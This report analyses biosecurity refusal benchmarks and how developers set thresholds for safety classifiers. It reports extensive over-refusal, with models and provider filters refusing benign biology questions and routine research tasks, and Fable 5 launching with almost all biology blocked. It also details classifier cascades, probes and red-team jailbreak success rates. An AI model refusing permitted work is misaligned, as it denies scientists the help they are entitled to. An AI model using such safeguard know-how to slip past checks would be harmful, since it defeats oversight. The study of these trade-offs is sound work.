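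J depends on which prompts count as hazards. The researchers' main version counts those in the dual-use tier. They also wrote a separate set of 15 prompts that any model should refuse, which gives another version of J. Each of the 15 states a harmful aim, asks for practical instructions and has no defensive or medical purpose. The last column of the next table uses the same data but assumes, more permissively, that a model should refuse those 15 prompts and answer the other 141.

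| Model (May 2026) | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Should-refuse set refused | J, dual-use tier as hazards | J, should-refuse set as hazards | J, all 141 prompts legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
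| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

On the main version, Grok 4.20 ranks first among the 19 models but seventh by refusal rate. Kimi K2.6 drops from first place to thirteenth.

### Whether refusing the dual-use tier is correct

The main version of J assumes that a model should refuse every dual-use prompt. This assumption is questionable because the dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research framing. The researchers deliberately removed such framing from the 15 should-refuse prompts, which is the main difference between the two sets.

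Gemini 3.1 Pro's rank depends heavily on which prompts a model is expected to refuse. It refused only 17% of the dual-use prompts, so it ranks eighth on the main version of J, which counts those prompts as hazards. It ranks second when the 15 should-refuse prompts count as the hazards instead. If models are also expected to answer every prompt that has a research framing, Gemini ranks first and Grok 4.20 falls to fifth. The public leaderboard for *RefusalBench* now ranks models by the should-refuse version.

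An attacker can claim a research purpose as easily as a virologist can, which is a good argument for the stricter labels. BioTIER's experts also think a public chatbot should refuse dual-use requests, whatever reason the user gives. The argument is weaker for a service that has already checked who its users are, where the permissive column may be more accurate. RefusalBench acknowledges that its data can't separate justified caution from over-refusal, and that doing so would require independent experts to judge the prompts.

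The should-refuse set avoids most of this dispute, but it has only 15 prompts, and they are easy. A model that refuses 82% of such prompts on average has a 5% chance of refusing all 15. The set is therefore better for identifying models with almost no safeguards, such as the three that refused at most 1.3% of the time, than for distinguishing good safeguards from very good ones.

J also gives equal weight to a percentage point of each kind of error and doesn't account for how rare hazards are. In the earlier example of a million biology questions, J is 0.94 at both the middle and the low threshold, yet the low threshold blocks 40,000 more legitimate questions and catches, on average, fewer than one additional hazard. J can help identify a model that refuses indiscriminately, but a developer can't use it to choose a threshold without accepting this trade-off.

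A fall in J can also be hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33% of the benign prompts and Opus 4.7 refused 77%, while both refused every dual-use prompt. J fell from 0.67 to 0.23, which the researchers describe as a step backwards, and it clearly was one for people who send benign requests like these. But because Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, the test could not detect any improvement in catching hazards. If Anthropic tightened its safeguards to catch harder cases, these prompts could show only the increase in wrong refusals. Claude Opus 4.8, which the researchers tested on 29 May 2026 with two of the three judges replaced, refused 57% of the benign prompts.

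### Differences between tasks and between kinds of answer

Average refusal rates hide large differences between fields. On benign prompts about human proteins, the four Anthropic models that *RefusalBench* covered in May 2026 together refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure, 84% of requests to design an enzyme and 100% of requests to make a protein more stable. The researchers had ranked the tasks in advance by how directly someone could act on the output, and refusals broadly followed that ranking. A detector that reacted only to the names of dangerous organisms couldn't produce this pattern, because none of these prompts involved such an organism. More recent models show a similar spread. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports refusal rates between 8.0% and 99.4% depending on the question set.

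Nearly all of the Anthropic refusals cited a safety policy in much the same form. This suggests that a separate filter produced most of them and that the model itself seldom evaluated the request. In a smaller trial, Sonnet 4.6 refused 42% of benign prompts under the standard instructions and 62% when the instructions also stated that the user was a credentialed researcher. The trial included only 12 benign prompts, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

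Counting only refusals and full answers also misses partial answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro fully answered 16% of the dual-use prompts and gave partial, hedged answers to another 64%. Nine of the 18 frontier models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partly answered at least a tenth of them. About a third of those partial answers mentioned a safety concern.

A partial answer could be a harmless overview or most of a protocol with a disclaimer attached. RefusalBench hasn't yet assessed which kind it recorded, and its headline score counts both as failures to refuse. This matters for judging OpenAI's models, because the company trains them to give only high-level answers on dual-use topics. BioTIER's rules might count such an answer as a refusal, because it gives general information in place of the substance the user requested.

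### Routine tasks and concealed hazards

BioTIER and RefusalBench send a single message and score the reply. Wintermute and colleagues instead tested agents, models that work through a task in many steps with files and software tools. A refusal at any step can end the task. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional red-team tasks. Each red-team task contains a hazard that becomes clear only when the agent analyses the data. The researchers ran every task three times with each of 16 combinations of a model and the software that operates it.

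In results published in July 2026, agents refused between 7% and 74% of routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of red-team tasks. Nearly every combination refused routine work more often than tasks with a concealed hazard, so J would be negative on these tasks. The two refusal rates also rose together, with a correlation of 0.91 across the 16 combinations. The researchers conclude that the agents refused mostly based on surface wording.

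This result is partly due to the benchmark's design. The routine tasks are full of terms that could trigger a filter, while the specialists wrote the red-team tasks to avoid obvious ones. A detector that responds to vocabulary was almost certain to flag the routine tasks and miss the red-team ones. The benchmark shows how safeguards handle deliberately misleading cases, which are worth testing because attackers have good reason to make their requests look ordinary. It doesn't show that safeguards refuse legitimate research more often than hazardous requests in everyday traffic.

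Refusing a routine task is not always an error. The researchers say these tasks are not "perfectly safe" and that developers may reasonably differ over how strict to be. They use scientific journals as their reference point. The journals had already published the methods, so a model that refuses is stricter than the journals were.

Most refusals came from the provider's filters before the agent had started to reason. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%. The researchers then asked agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok models correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of red-team tasks, compared with 13% before. The researchers see promise in this approach, but in one GPT-5.5 setup the model's own refusals of routine tasks reached 20%. Neither increase is well established, because the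 filters blocked so many tasks that few were left to judge.

A later test by LatchBio, a company where several of the benchmark's authors work, was more encouraging. In the second half of 2026, xAI's Grok 4.6 became the only model the company had tested that both refused more than half of the red-team tasks and answered more than half of the routine ones. Nearly all of its refusals came from the model's own reasoning instead of a filter. Passing 50% on both sets is a modest standard, but the result shows that a model can do reasonably well on both at once.

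LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, from the same period, also tested six standalone classifiers on 73 of the tasks. Llama Guard 4 caught the most hazards, 76%, but flagged 55% of the routine tasks, which gives a J of about 0.2. Mistral's Shieldstral outputs a score and leaves the threshold to the user, so the testers could try every setting, but none worked. Shieldstral scored a randomly chosen hazardous task higher than a randomly chosen routine one only 41% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

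For a developer, this is the clearest sign that the threshold isn't the problem, because moving it can't help when the scores are in the wrong order. However, the test was hard, since most of these classifiers are general-purpose tools and the tasks included long stretches of biological data. It also examined only one safeguard layer, while commercial systems combine several.

### How far the scores can be trusted

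The same model can look permissive on one benchmark and strict on another. GPT-5.5 refused at most about 2% of BioTIER's harmless prompts on 11 May 2026. In the same month it refused 58% of RefusalBench's benign prompts, and in results from July, refusals kept it from completing about 44% of BioSecBench-Refusal's routine tasks. BioTIER's harmless prompts are mostly conceptual questions, while the other two benchmarks ask the model to design or analyse something. A single false positive rate for biology would hide these differences, and scientists need the rate for their own kind of work.

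None of the benchmarks is large enough to check the very low error rates that developers aim for. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless questions would have almost a one in four chance of flagging none of BioTIER's 144. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 different harmless questions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one flag. Sending each prompt ten times doesn't solve this, because it measures how consistent the model is on the same questions.

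Outside testers see only one setting of each safeguard. They learn whether a request got through, but not how close its score came to the threshold, so they can't draw the ROC curve or predict how a different threshold would change the results. They often can't tell whether a detector or the model's training caused a refusal.

Access from the developer can fill some of these gaps. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026), OpenAI supplied versions of the same model with different safeguards. On one hazardous task, an early version without biological classifiers rarely refused, while the versions with full safeguards always did. Ordinary users would have seen only the full safeguards, so they could not have known that the model itself rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

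Single messages lack the context of a real conversation, which might reveal a hazard or make an odd question look ordinary. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they didn't test languages other than English or deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards. A high score for correct refusals therefore measures how a model responds to people who ask directly.

The benchmarks don't measure harm either. An answer may provide no uplift, which is the additional ability a person gains from a model's help. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which AI models from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant overall advantage in virology-related laboratory work. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviews the participants' conversations and finds that the models often gave wrong advice. It also finds that newer models' advice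 was more accurate, so the 2025 result is a poor guide to current systems. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines the gap between biosecurity tests and actual danger more generally.

The scores also don't measure how much harm a wrong refusal does. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (September 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about preparing clinical samples for sequencing that all the other models answered. A benchmark would record one wrong refusal whether the researcher lost a few minutes switching models or gave up on the idea.

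The people who write the labels have interests of their own. SecureBio works to prevent biological catastrophes, so it might be inclined to label more questions as hazardous. Its funding for BioTIER came from Sentinel Bio, Coefficient Giving and several AI companies, including some whose models may appear in the results. The BioTIER paper declares no conflict of interest and says that the funders had no role in the prompts or the analysis.

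BioSecBench-Refusal may lean the other way. Many of its authors work at LatchBio or American Wetware, companies that use AI for biotechnology, and it includes no statement about funding or competing interests. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware says of using frontier AI for bioengineering, "my daily experience is one of frustration".

These interests don't show that either group got its labels wrong, but they are a reason to want outsiders to check the labels. Few outsiders can. SecureBio shares BioTIER's prompts only with AI developers and vetted researchers, to keep the hazardous ones from spreading. Wintermute and colleagues have released only two of their 107 tasks for the same reason. RefusalBench publishes its code and data but withholds the 15 should-refuse prompts, so readers can dispute its contested dual-use labels more easily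 than those in the other two benchmarks.

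## Choosing a threshold from the costs of each error

A developer that has measured its detector's error rates well, using labels everyone accepts, still has to decide how many wrong refusals it would accept to prevent one missed hazard. Decision theory has a short formula for turning that judgement into a threshold, but the numbers it requires are hard to find because nobody knows how much harm a missed hazard would do or how often hazards occur.

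### The cost-weighted rule

The standard rule, which Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out for classifiers in general, is to make whichever decision has the lower expected cost. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. If an exchange has a calibrated score p, then p is the real probability that it is hazardous, and

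expected cost of answering = p × C_FN

expected cost of refusing = (1 − p) × C_FP

Refusing is cheaper when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP. Solving for p gives the rule:

refuse when p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing a hazard is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly refusing a question, the threshold is a 1/1,001 chance that the question is hazardous, or about 0.1%. The developer should then refuse even a question that has a 99.8% chance of being legitimate. Elkan similarly points out that a bank can be right to decline a large credit card transaction that is probably genuine.

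The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. A developer therefore has to say how many wrong refusals would be as bad as one missed hazard, but doesn't have to put a price on an epidemic.

The same rule can be written in terms of evidence, which is more useful when a score isn't calibrated to real traffic. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more common an exchange like this one is among hazardous exchanges than among legitimate ones. If b is the base rate, the odds of a hazard before anyone looks at the text are b ÷ (1 − b), and Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio. The rule becomes:

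refuse when likelihood ratio > (C_FP ÷ C_FN) × (1 − b) ÷ b

The probability that a score implies depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose a developer trains a detector on examples of which half are hazardous, and the detector gives an exchange a score of 0.99. In the training mix, that means a 99% probability of a hazard. Elkan gives a formula for converting such a score to a new base rate. If only one real exchange in 100,000 is hazardous, the converted probability is about 0.1%, which is almost exactly the threshold in the example above. The conversion assumes that hazardous exchanges in real traffic are rarer than in the training data but otherwise similar, and real attackers may write differently.

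### A worked example

In the earlier example, ten of a million biology questions were hazardous, so b is one in 100,000. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the likelihood ratio has to exceed 99,999 ÷ 1,000, so the evidence must favour a hazard by about 100 to 1. If a miss is 100,000 times as bad, the required ratio falls to about 1, and the developer should refuse anything that looks even slightly more like a hazardous question than a legitimate one.

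To compare whole policies, a developer can calculate the expected cost per query. If s is the share of hazards caught and f is the false positive rate,

expected cost per query = b × (1 − s) × C_FN + (1 − b) × f × C_FP

The next table applies this formula to the three invented thresholds from the first section, and to answering everything and refusing everything. Costs are totals for the million questions, with one wrong refusal counted as 1.

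| Policy | Hazards missed | Legitimate questions blocked | Cost if a miss = 1,000 | Cost if a miss = 10,000 | Cost if a miss = 100,000 | Cost if a miss = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 10 | 0 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| High threshold | 3 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 31,000 | 301,000 | 3,001,000 |
| Middle threshold | 0.5 | 10,000 | 10,500 | 15,000 | 60,000 | 510,000 |
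| Low threshold | 0.1 | 50,000 | 50,100 | 51,000 | 60,000 | 150,000 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 999,990 | about 1 million | about 1 million | about 1 million | about 1 million |

The high threshold is best when a miss is as bad as 1,000 wrong refusals. At that ratio, the middle threshold is slightly worse than having no detector, even though it catches 95% of hazards. When a miss is as bad as a million wrong refusals, the low threshold is the best of the five.

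Both the cost ratio and the base rate are guesses, and a tenfold error in either changes the evidence required tenfold. To see how this affects users, suppose a detector's average scores for hazardous and legitimate questions are four standard deviations apart, under the bell-curve assumptions of the second section. The developer guesses that a miss is as bad as 1,000 wrong refusals and that one question in 100,000 is hazardous. The table shows the best threshold if those guesses are right and if they are wrong.

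| How good the guesses are | Evidence required | Hazards caught | Blocked per million legitimate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ten times too high | 10,000 to 1 | 38% | 8 |
| One ten times too high | 1,000 to 1 | 61% | 100 |
| Both right | 100 to 1 | 80% | 800 |
| One ten times too low | 10 to 1 | 92% | 5,000 |
| Both ten times too low | 1 to 1 | 98% | 23,000 |

A rough estimate of how many wrong refusals are as bad as one miss is much better than none. Scientists would notice the difference between 8 blocked questions and 23,000, but the total harm from both kinds of error is less sensitive to the estimate than that difference suggests. If a miss is really as bad as 10,000 wrong refusals and the developer assumes 1,000, its threshold produces total harm about 60% above the minimum. If the true figure is 1,000 and the developer assumes 10,000, the total is about double the minimum.

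### The cost ratio behind Youden's J

Some people try to avoid choosing a cost ratio by picking the threshold that maximises Youden's J, which is s − f. But this only hides the choice. Minimising the expected cost per query is the same as maximising

b × C_FN × s − (1 − b) × C_FP × f

This is a multiple of s − f only when the two weights are equal, that is, when b × C_FN = (1 − b) × C_FP. At a base rate of one in 100,000, maximising J is optimal only if a miss costs 99,999 times as much as a wrong refusal. The middle and low thresholds have the same J, but their costs in the table are equal only in the column where a miss costs 100,000.

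Because J is calculated without the base rate, the costs it implies change with the population, as Smits (2010) shows in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*. If a quarter of the people taking a medical test are ill, maximising J gives one missed patient the same weight as three false alarms. If three quarters are ill, one false alarm gets the same weight as three missed patients. It is hard to see why a doctor's priorities would reverse in this way.

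Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, illustrate the harm with data on 4,658 people, 30% of whom died of heart disease within 30 years. The cut-off that maximised J was a predicted risk of 30.6%. If a doctor's cost ratio implied a threshold much higher or lower than that, using the J cut-off was worse than treating everyone or treating no one.

Smits does defend J for screening a population in which few people are ill, if a positive result only means seeing a doctor. The first detector in a cascade is similar, because a wrong flag there only leads to a second check. C_FP is tiny, so a very high cost ratio is reasonable. A detector that cuts off a scientist's answer needs a deliberately chosen ratio.

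### Capping one error

A developer that can't estimate the costs can instead set a maximum for one error rate and minimize the other. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for data in which one class is rare, notes that the cost-weighted approach needs cost figures and gives no guarantee about either error rate. The Neyman–Pearson approach can provide a guarantee without cost figures.

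Setting a threshold by capping the false positive rate doesn't require knowing the base rate. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives an example in which a 5% cap puts the threshold at a score of 1.65. That threshold doesn't change when positive cases become twice as common as negative ones. A rule that minimises the total number of errors lowers its threshold to 0.65, which raises its false positive rate to 25.7%.

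Choosing a threshold at which the detector flags, say, 0.1% of a sample of legitimate questions does not guarantee that it will flag at most 0.1% of all legitimate questions. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) shows this with a simulation. The sample may happen to contain unusually easy questions, so the true rate is about as likely as not to be higher than 0.1%.

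The paper's solution is to hold back some legitimate examples from training, rank them by score, and place the threshold high enough in the ranking to leave a margin for bad luck. In the simplest case, the developer sets the threshold at the highest score among n held-back examples. The true false positive rate can then exceed a cap α only if all n examples missed the top-scoring α of legitimate questions, which has a probability of

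(1 − α)^n

For a cap of 0.1% and a 5% risk of exceeding it, n must be at least 2,995. With fewer examples, this method can't provide the guarantee at any threshold.

Developers can collect thousands of legitimate biology questions, so they can check whether a detector stays under a cap on false positives. A cap on misses is harder to check. To be 95% sure that a detector misses no more than 1% of hazards, a developer would have to test it on 299 hazardous exchanges that resemble what real attackers send, and it would have to catch all of them.

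Caps also help to compare systems fairly. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) compared two ways of filtering a model's inputs and outputs at settings where both refused 4.0% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. One answered 4.6% of all unsafe prompts and the other 5.6%. Without a shared cap, a difference that small could have arisen just because one filter was set more strictly.

But a developer that caps the false positive rate is still judging how much worse a miss is than a wrong refusal, even if it hasn't thought about it. For the four-standard-deviation detector and a base rate of one in 100,000, a 0.1% cap is the best policy only if a miss is about 1,300 times as bad as a wrong refusal. A 1% cap is best only if a miss is about 27,000 times as bad, a ratio about twenty times higher.

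### Comparing thresholds when people dispute the costs

Doctors face a similar problem, because patients differ in how much they fear a disease and how much they fear its treatment. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed calculating how well each test performs over the whole range of preferences that people might hold, instead of settling on one. Their measure is the net benefit:

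net benefit = s × b − f × (1 − b) × w

Here w is C_FP ÷ C_FN, the harm of one false alarm as a fraction of the harm of one missed hazard. If a missed hazard is as bad as 10,000 wrong refusals, the middle threshold in the million-question example has a net benefit of 8.5 hazards per million questions. This is as good as catching 8.5 of the ten hazards without refusing any legitimate questions. The net benefit is 6.9 at the high threshold and 4.9 at the low one.

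*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses prostate cancer biopsies as its example. A doctor who would perform at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%, and treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In the paper's hypothetical data, using a statistical model to decide whom to biopsy is better than biopsying everyone or no one, unless the threshold is below 2% or 3%. Few people would want a threshold that low for such an invasive procedure, so doctors with different priorities can agree to use the model.

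Applied to the five policies in the worked example, the same method gives these ranges:

| One miss is as bad as | Best of the five policies |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 140 wrong refusals | Answer everything |
| 140 to 3,600 | High threshold |
| 3,600 to 100,000 | Middle threshold |
| 100,000 to 9.5 million | Low threshold |
| More than 9.5 million | Refuse everything |

A biologist who thinks a miss is as bad as 5,000 wrong refusals and a security official who puts it at 80,000 can both support the middle threshold without settling their disagreement. If their estimates fall on opposite sides of a point where the best threshold changes, they at least know which disagreement affects the choice.

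Choosing a threshold is difficult for AI developers because the plausible estimates of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm vary so widely. For a prostate biopsy, Vickers and colleagues consider any threshold above 20% unreasonable, so a miss is plausibly about 4 to a few dozen times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In biosecurity, the ratio could be anywhere from hundreds to millions. Anthropic's constitution sets a one-in-a-million standard for the most dangerous tasks, which under the cost-weighted rule means treating a miss as about a million times as bad as a wrong refusal.

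Decision-curve analysis also needs a base rate. If hazards were ten times as common, every boundary in the table would be ten times lower. Developers can't estimate the base rate from a detector's test set, because they choose how many hazardous examples to put in it. Rousson and Zumbrunn discuss the same problem in medical studies that recruit fixed numbers of ill and healthy people, where the share of ill people in the study doesn't reflect how common the illness is.

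### What a missed hazard costs

The expected cost of a missed hazard is much smaller than the cost of a biological attack, because most hazardous answers would not lead to one. It depends on how much the answer raises the chance of an attack. As a hypothetical example, if an attack would do a trillion dollars of damage and one missed exchange raises its probability by one in a million, the expected cost of the miss is a million dollars. If a wrong refusal costs a scientist $10 worth of time, the miss is 100,000 times as costly.

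That calculation still assumes that a refusal prevents all of the harm. Elkan's general rule allows correct decisions to have costs too:

threshold = (C_FP − C_TN) ÷ [(C_FP − C_TN) + (C_FN − C_TP)]

C_TN is the cost of correctly answering a legitimate question, and C_TP is the cost that remains after correctly refusing a hazardous one. If nine out of ten refused attackers would get an equally good answer elsewhere, C_TP is 90% of C_FN. Refusing then prevents only $100,000 of expected harm, and the ratio falls to 10,000. In the worked example, this makes the middle threshold clearly better than the low one. If every refused attacker would get an equally good answer elsewhere, refusing would prevent no harm.

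The cost of a miss depends on which model gives the answer and what else is available at the time. In August 2026, Anthropic said its assessments showed that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities that were not available anywhere else, which is a reason for a high ratio. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes a user whom its safeguards had limited to its weakest class of models, and estimates that those models helped the user substantially less than its stronger ones would have. The same report describes a platform that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse, so C_TP is not zero.

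Costs also vary from one question to the next. Elkan notes that a bank loses more by approving a large fraudulent payment than a small one, so a single threshold for all payments would be wrong. The same is true in biology, where some answers could contribute to a pandemic and others to harming one person. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes rating each request on five features of its technical content. Three of these, the offensive risk, the defensive benefit and how often legitimate users would make such a request, correspond roughly to C_FN, C_FP and the base rate. The framework covers cybersecurity, and defensive benefit may be harder to judge in biology, where it can take years of research to appear.

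### What a wrong refusal costs

Some wrong refusals do little harm. Rob Patro, who maintains a widely used program for analysing RNA sequencing data, describes one in *Fable is not a useful model* (2026). Patro spent some time preparing detailed instructions for Fable 5 to help rewrite the program in another programming language. The system immediately flagged the request and offered to send it to Claude Opus 4.8. Opus models had already helped Patro convert several other programs fairly smoothly, and the rewrite eventually happened. The direct harm was the lost use of a stronger model and probably some irritation, but a developer is also harmed when its users conclude that a model isn't worth trying.

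The alternative may even be better. bede.im reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused the question about clinical samples, while two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each gave an answer that an expert colleague graded at 85%. Claude Opus 5 scored 75%. The DeepSeek answer took under four minutes and cost five cents. This was one question and one grader, but it suggests that a researcher who switches models may lose only minutes.

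If scientists can easily switch to another model, they lose less when they are refused. This lowers C_FP, which is a reason to refuse more. If attackers can switch as easily, a refusal also prevents less harm, which is a reason to refuse less. The ratio of the two costs changes only if one group can switch more easily than the other. For example, an open-weight model may be good enough for a scientist's routine laboratory question but not for the hardest steps of a weapons project, which would make switching easier for the scientist.

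Wrong refusals do far more harm when no other model can do the work. If one delays a treatment by a week, patients suffer, and that harm won't appear in any log of blocked requests. A few such delays could outweigh thousands of cases like Patro's. An average cost of $10 per refusal would then be far too low, just as an average cost for misses would be if it left out pandemics.

Elkan warns against measuring the two costs from different starting points. A well-known dataset on bank loans comes with a cost table in which refusing a good customer costs the bank 1 and refusing a bad customer costs 0. But the bank has the same cash in both cases, because it hasn't lent anything. Whoever made the table counted the lost profit on the good customer as a cost but measured everything else as actual losses. A developer could make a similar mistake by counting a delayed medicine as a cost of refusing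 and the same medicine again as a benefit of answering.

### How often hazards occur

The September 2026 threat report illustrates how little anyone knows about the base rate. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic doesn't say how many did, and it doesn't assert that the scientists in its detailed case studies intended any harm.

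Those 35 efforts are not enough to calculate a base rate, because Anthropic doesn't report how many biology exchanges its models handled in the same month. The search also covered only one group of users, so it would miss a lone attacker with no connection to a state. And a single research effort can include many exchanges, since one researcher in the case studies exchanged thousands of messages with Claude.

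Invented figures can illustrate the uncertainty. Suppose that between one and ten of the 35 efforts were truly hazardous, that each involved between ten and 1,000 hazardous exchanges, and that users sent 100 million biology questions that month. The base rate would then be between one in 10 million and one in 10,000. If one miss is as bad as 1,000 wrong refusals, the evidence needed to justify a refusal would be 10,000 to 1 at the lowest base rate and 10 to 1 at the highest.

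Expert opinion doesn't do much to narrow the estimate of this risk. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom said that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within two to three years. The formula requires the size of the risk, but this result gives only its direction. Anthropic says its own cases are evidence that state actors of concern are using its models for dual-use research, not that biological threats aided by Claude are imminent.

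### Whether a catastrophic cost justifies refusing everything

If one missed exchange could contribute to a pandemic, C_FN may seem too large to weigh against scientists' wasted time. On this view, the threshold is practically zero and the developer should refuse every biology question. Anthropic came close to this when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic".

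In the worked example, refusing everything beats the low threshold only if a miss is worse than 9.5 million wrong refusals. If each wrong refusal costs $10, a miss would have to cost more than $95 million, so a single answer would have to raise the probability of a trillion-dollar attack by about one in 10,000. That increase seems far too large for most biology questions, but less obviously so for the most dangerous questions put to the most capable models. A worse attack or a higher base rate would reduce the increase required.

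How much a developer has to block also depends on how good its detector is. Suppose one miss really is as bad as 10 million wrong refusals. If the average scores of hazardous and legitimate questions are four standard deviations apart, the best threshold blocks about 20% of legitimate questions and misses fewer than one hazard in a thousand. If they are only two standard deviations apart, it blocks about 90% of legitimate questions. The risk of a catastrophic miss can therefore justify near-total refusal when the detector is poor, but less so as the detector improves. Anthropic's decisions fit this pattern. It says the alternative to a very broad detector was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months. In August 2026, after retraining the detector, it cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

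C_FN has to be finite, even when a miss could be catastrophic. If it were infinite, any policy with the slightest chance of a miss would have an infinite expected cost, and the developer couldn't use the formula to rank such policies. The developer would have to block chemistry and computing questions too, and in the end not release the model at all. A wrongful refusal could also have an infinite cost, because the blocked research might have produced the vaccine that stopped a pandemic. When both errors can be catastrophic, the developer still has to compare their probabilities.

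There is also evidence that strict models aren't necessarily safe. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often they refused harmless prompts and how often they complied with harmful ones. Airavata refused 41% of the harmless prompts and still complied with 12% of the harmful ones, while Llama 3 8B refused 11% and complied with 0.3%. These results don't refute the argument for refusing everything, because a total block catches every hazard. The prompts were also general, and many were about subjects such as persuasion or politics.

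The argument is most convincing for a narrow group of requests that would help most with a mass-casualty weapon and that few legitimate scientists send. For those requests, C_FN is very high and refusing them all affects few people. Applying the same policy to every biology question would also block the many students asking about cell division, whose questions have almost no chance of contributing to a weapon.

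## How published systems set their thresholds

Developers have published several procedures for setting a threshold, and none starts from an estimate of the harm a missed hazard would do. Anthropic decides how often it is willing to interrupt ordinary conversation. Google DeepMind gives each kind of error a weight and minimises the weighted total. OpenAI decides how much of the biology on its service to inspect closely. Each choice still implies a judgement about how harmful each kind of error is. Working backwards from the threshold, using a rule that weights errors by their harm, gives a rough estimate of that judgement.

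### Anthropic's cap on ordinary conversation

Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, checked the user's question and the model's answer separately. Anthropic reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get past Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. But the system refused 0.38% of production traffic and needed about 24% more computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues built the 2026 version, Constitutional Classifiers++, by first replacing the separate checks with one classifier that reads the question and answer together. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it to form a cascade, and later replaced the smaller classifier with a probe. While comparing designs, they generally set thresholds so that a classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat. This limits wrong refusals in general conversation, but it doesn't limit how many harmful exchanges the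 classifier misses.

To estimate the misses, they paid people to attack each system by trying to get answers to eight hazardous questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Production traffic refused | Computing, relative to the rebuilt 2025 design |
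|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Cascade with a probe (final system) | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final system refused slightly more traffic than the two before it, but it needed far less computing and had the lowest vulnerability rate. The refusal rates come from far more data than the vulnerability rate, which is based on a single successful attack in about 198,000 attempts. One success is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 0.028 per 1,000, and the top of that range is higher than the rate for the rebuilt 2025 design.

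Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But the rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the drop doesn't depend on the new architecture. Cunningham and colleagues don't explain why the rebuilt version refused less than the original. A different threshold, newer classifiers or different traffic could each account for it.

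The company's announcement also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, while the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The two are nearly equal if harmful queries are very rare. The researchers publish the formula that combines the final system's two scores, but neither threshold nor the share of WildChat that the system would refuse. Outsiders therefore know how often it refuses, but not how Anthropic chose that rate.

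### Why a probe that only escalates can use a lower threshold

Cunningham and colleagues used hazardous examples to set the threshold of the smaller classifier in the two-classifier cascade. They set it low enough to flag the vast majority of recorded attacks, which sent about 10% of traffic to the larger classifier. In the final system, the probe escalated 5.5% of traffic.

The probe's threshold can be low because a false alarm uses only a little extra computing, and the user still gets an answer. A miss is more serious because no later classifier examines an exchange that the probe lets through, so the cascade can't catch a larger share of hazards than the probe does.

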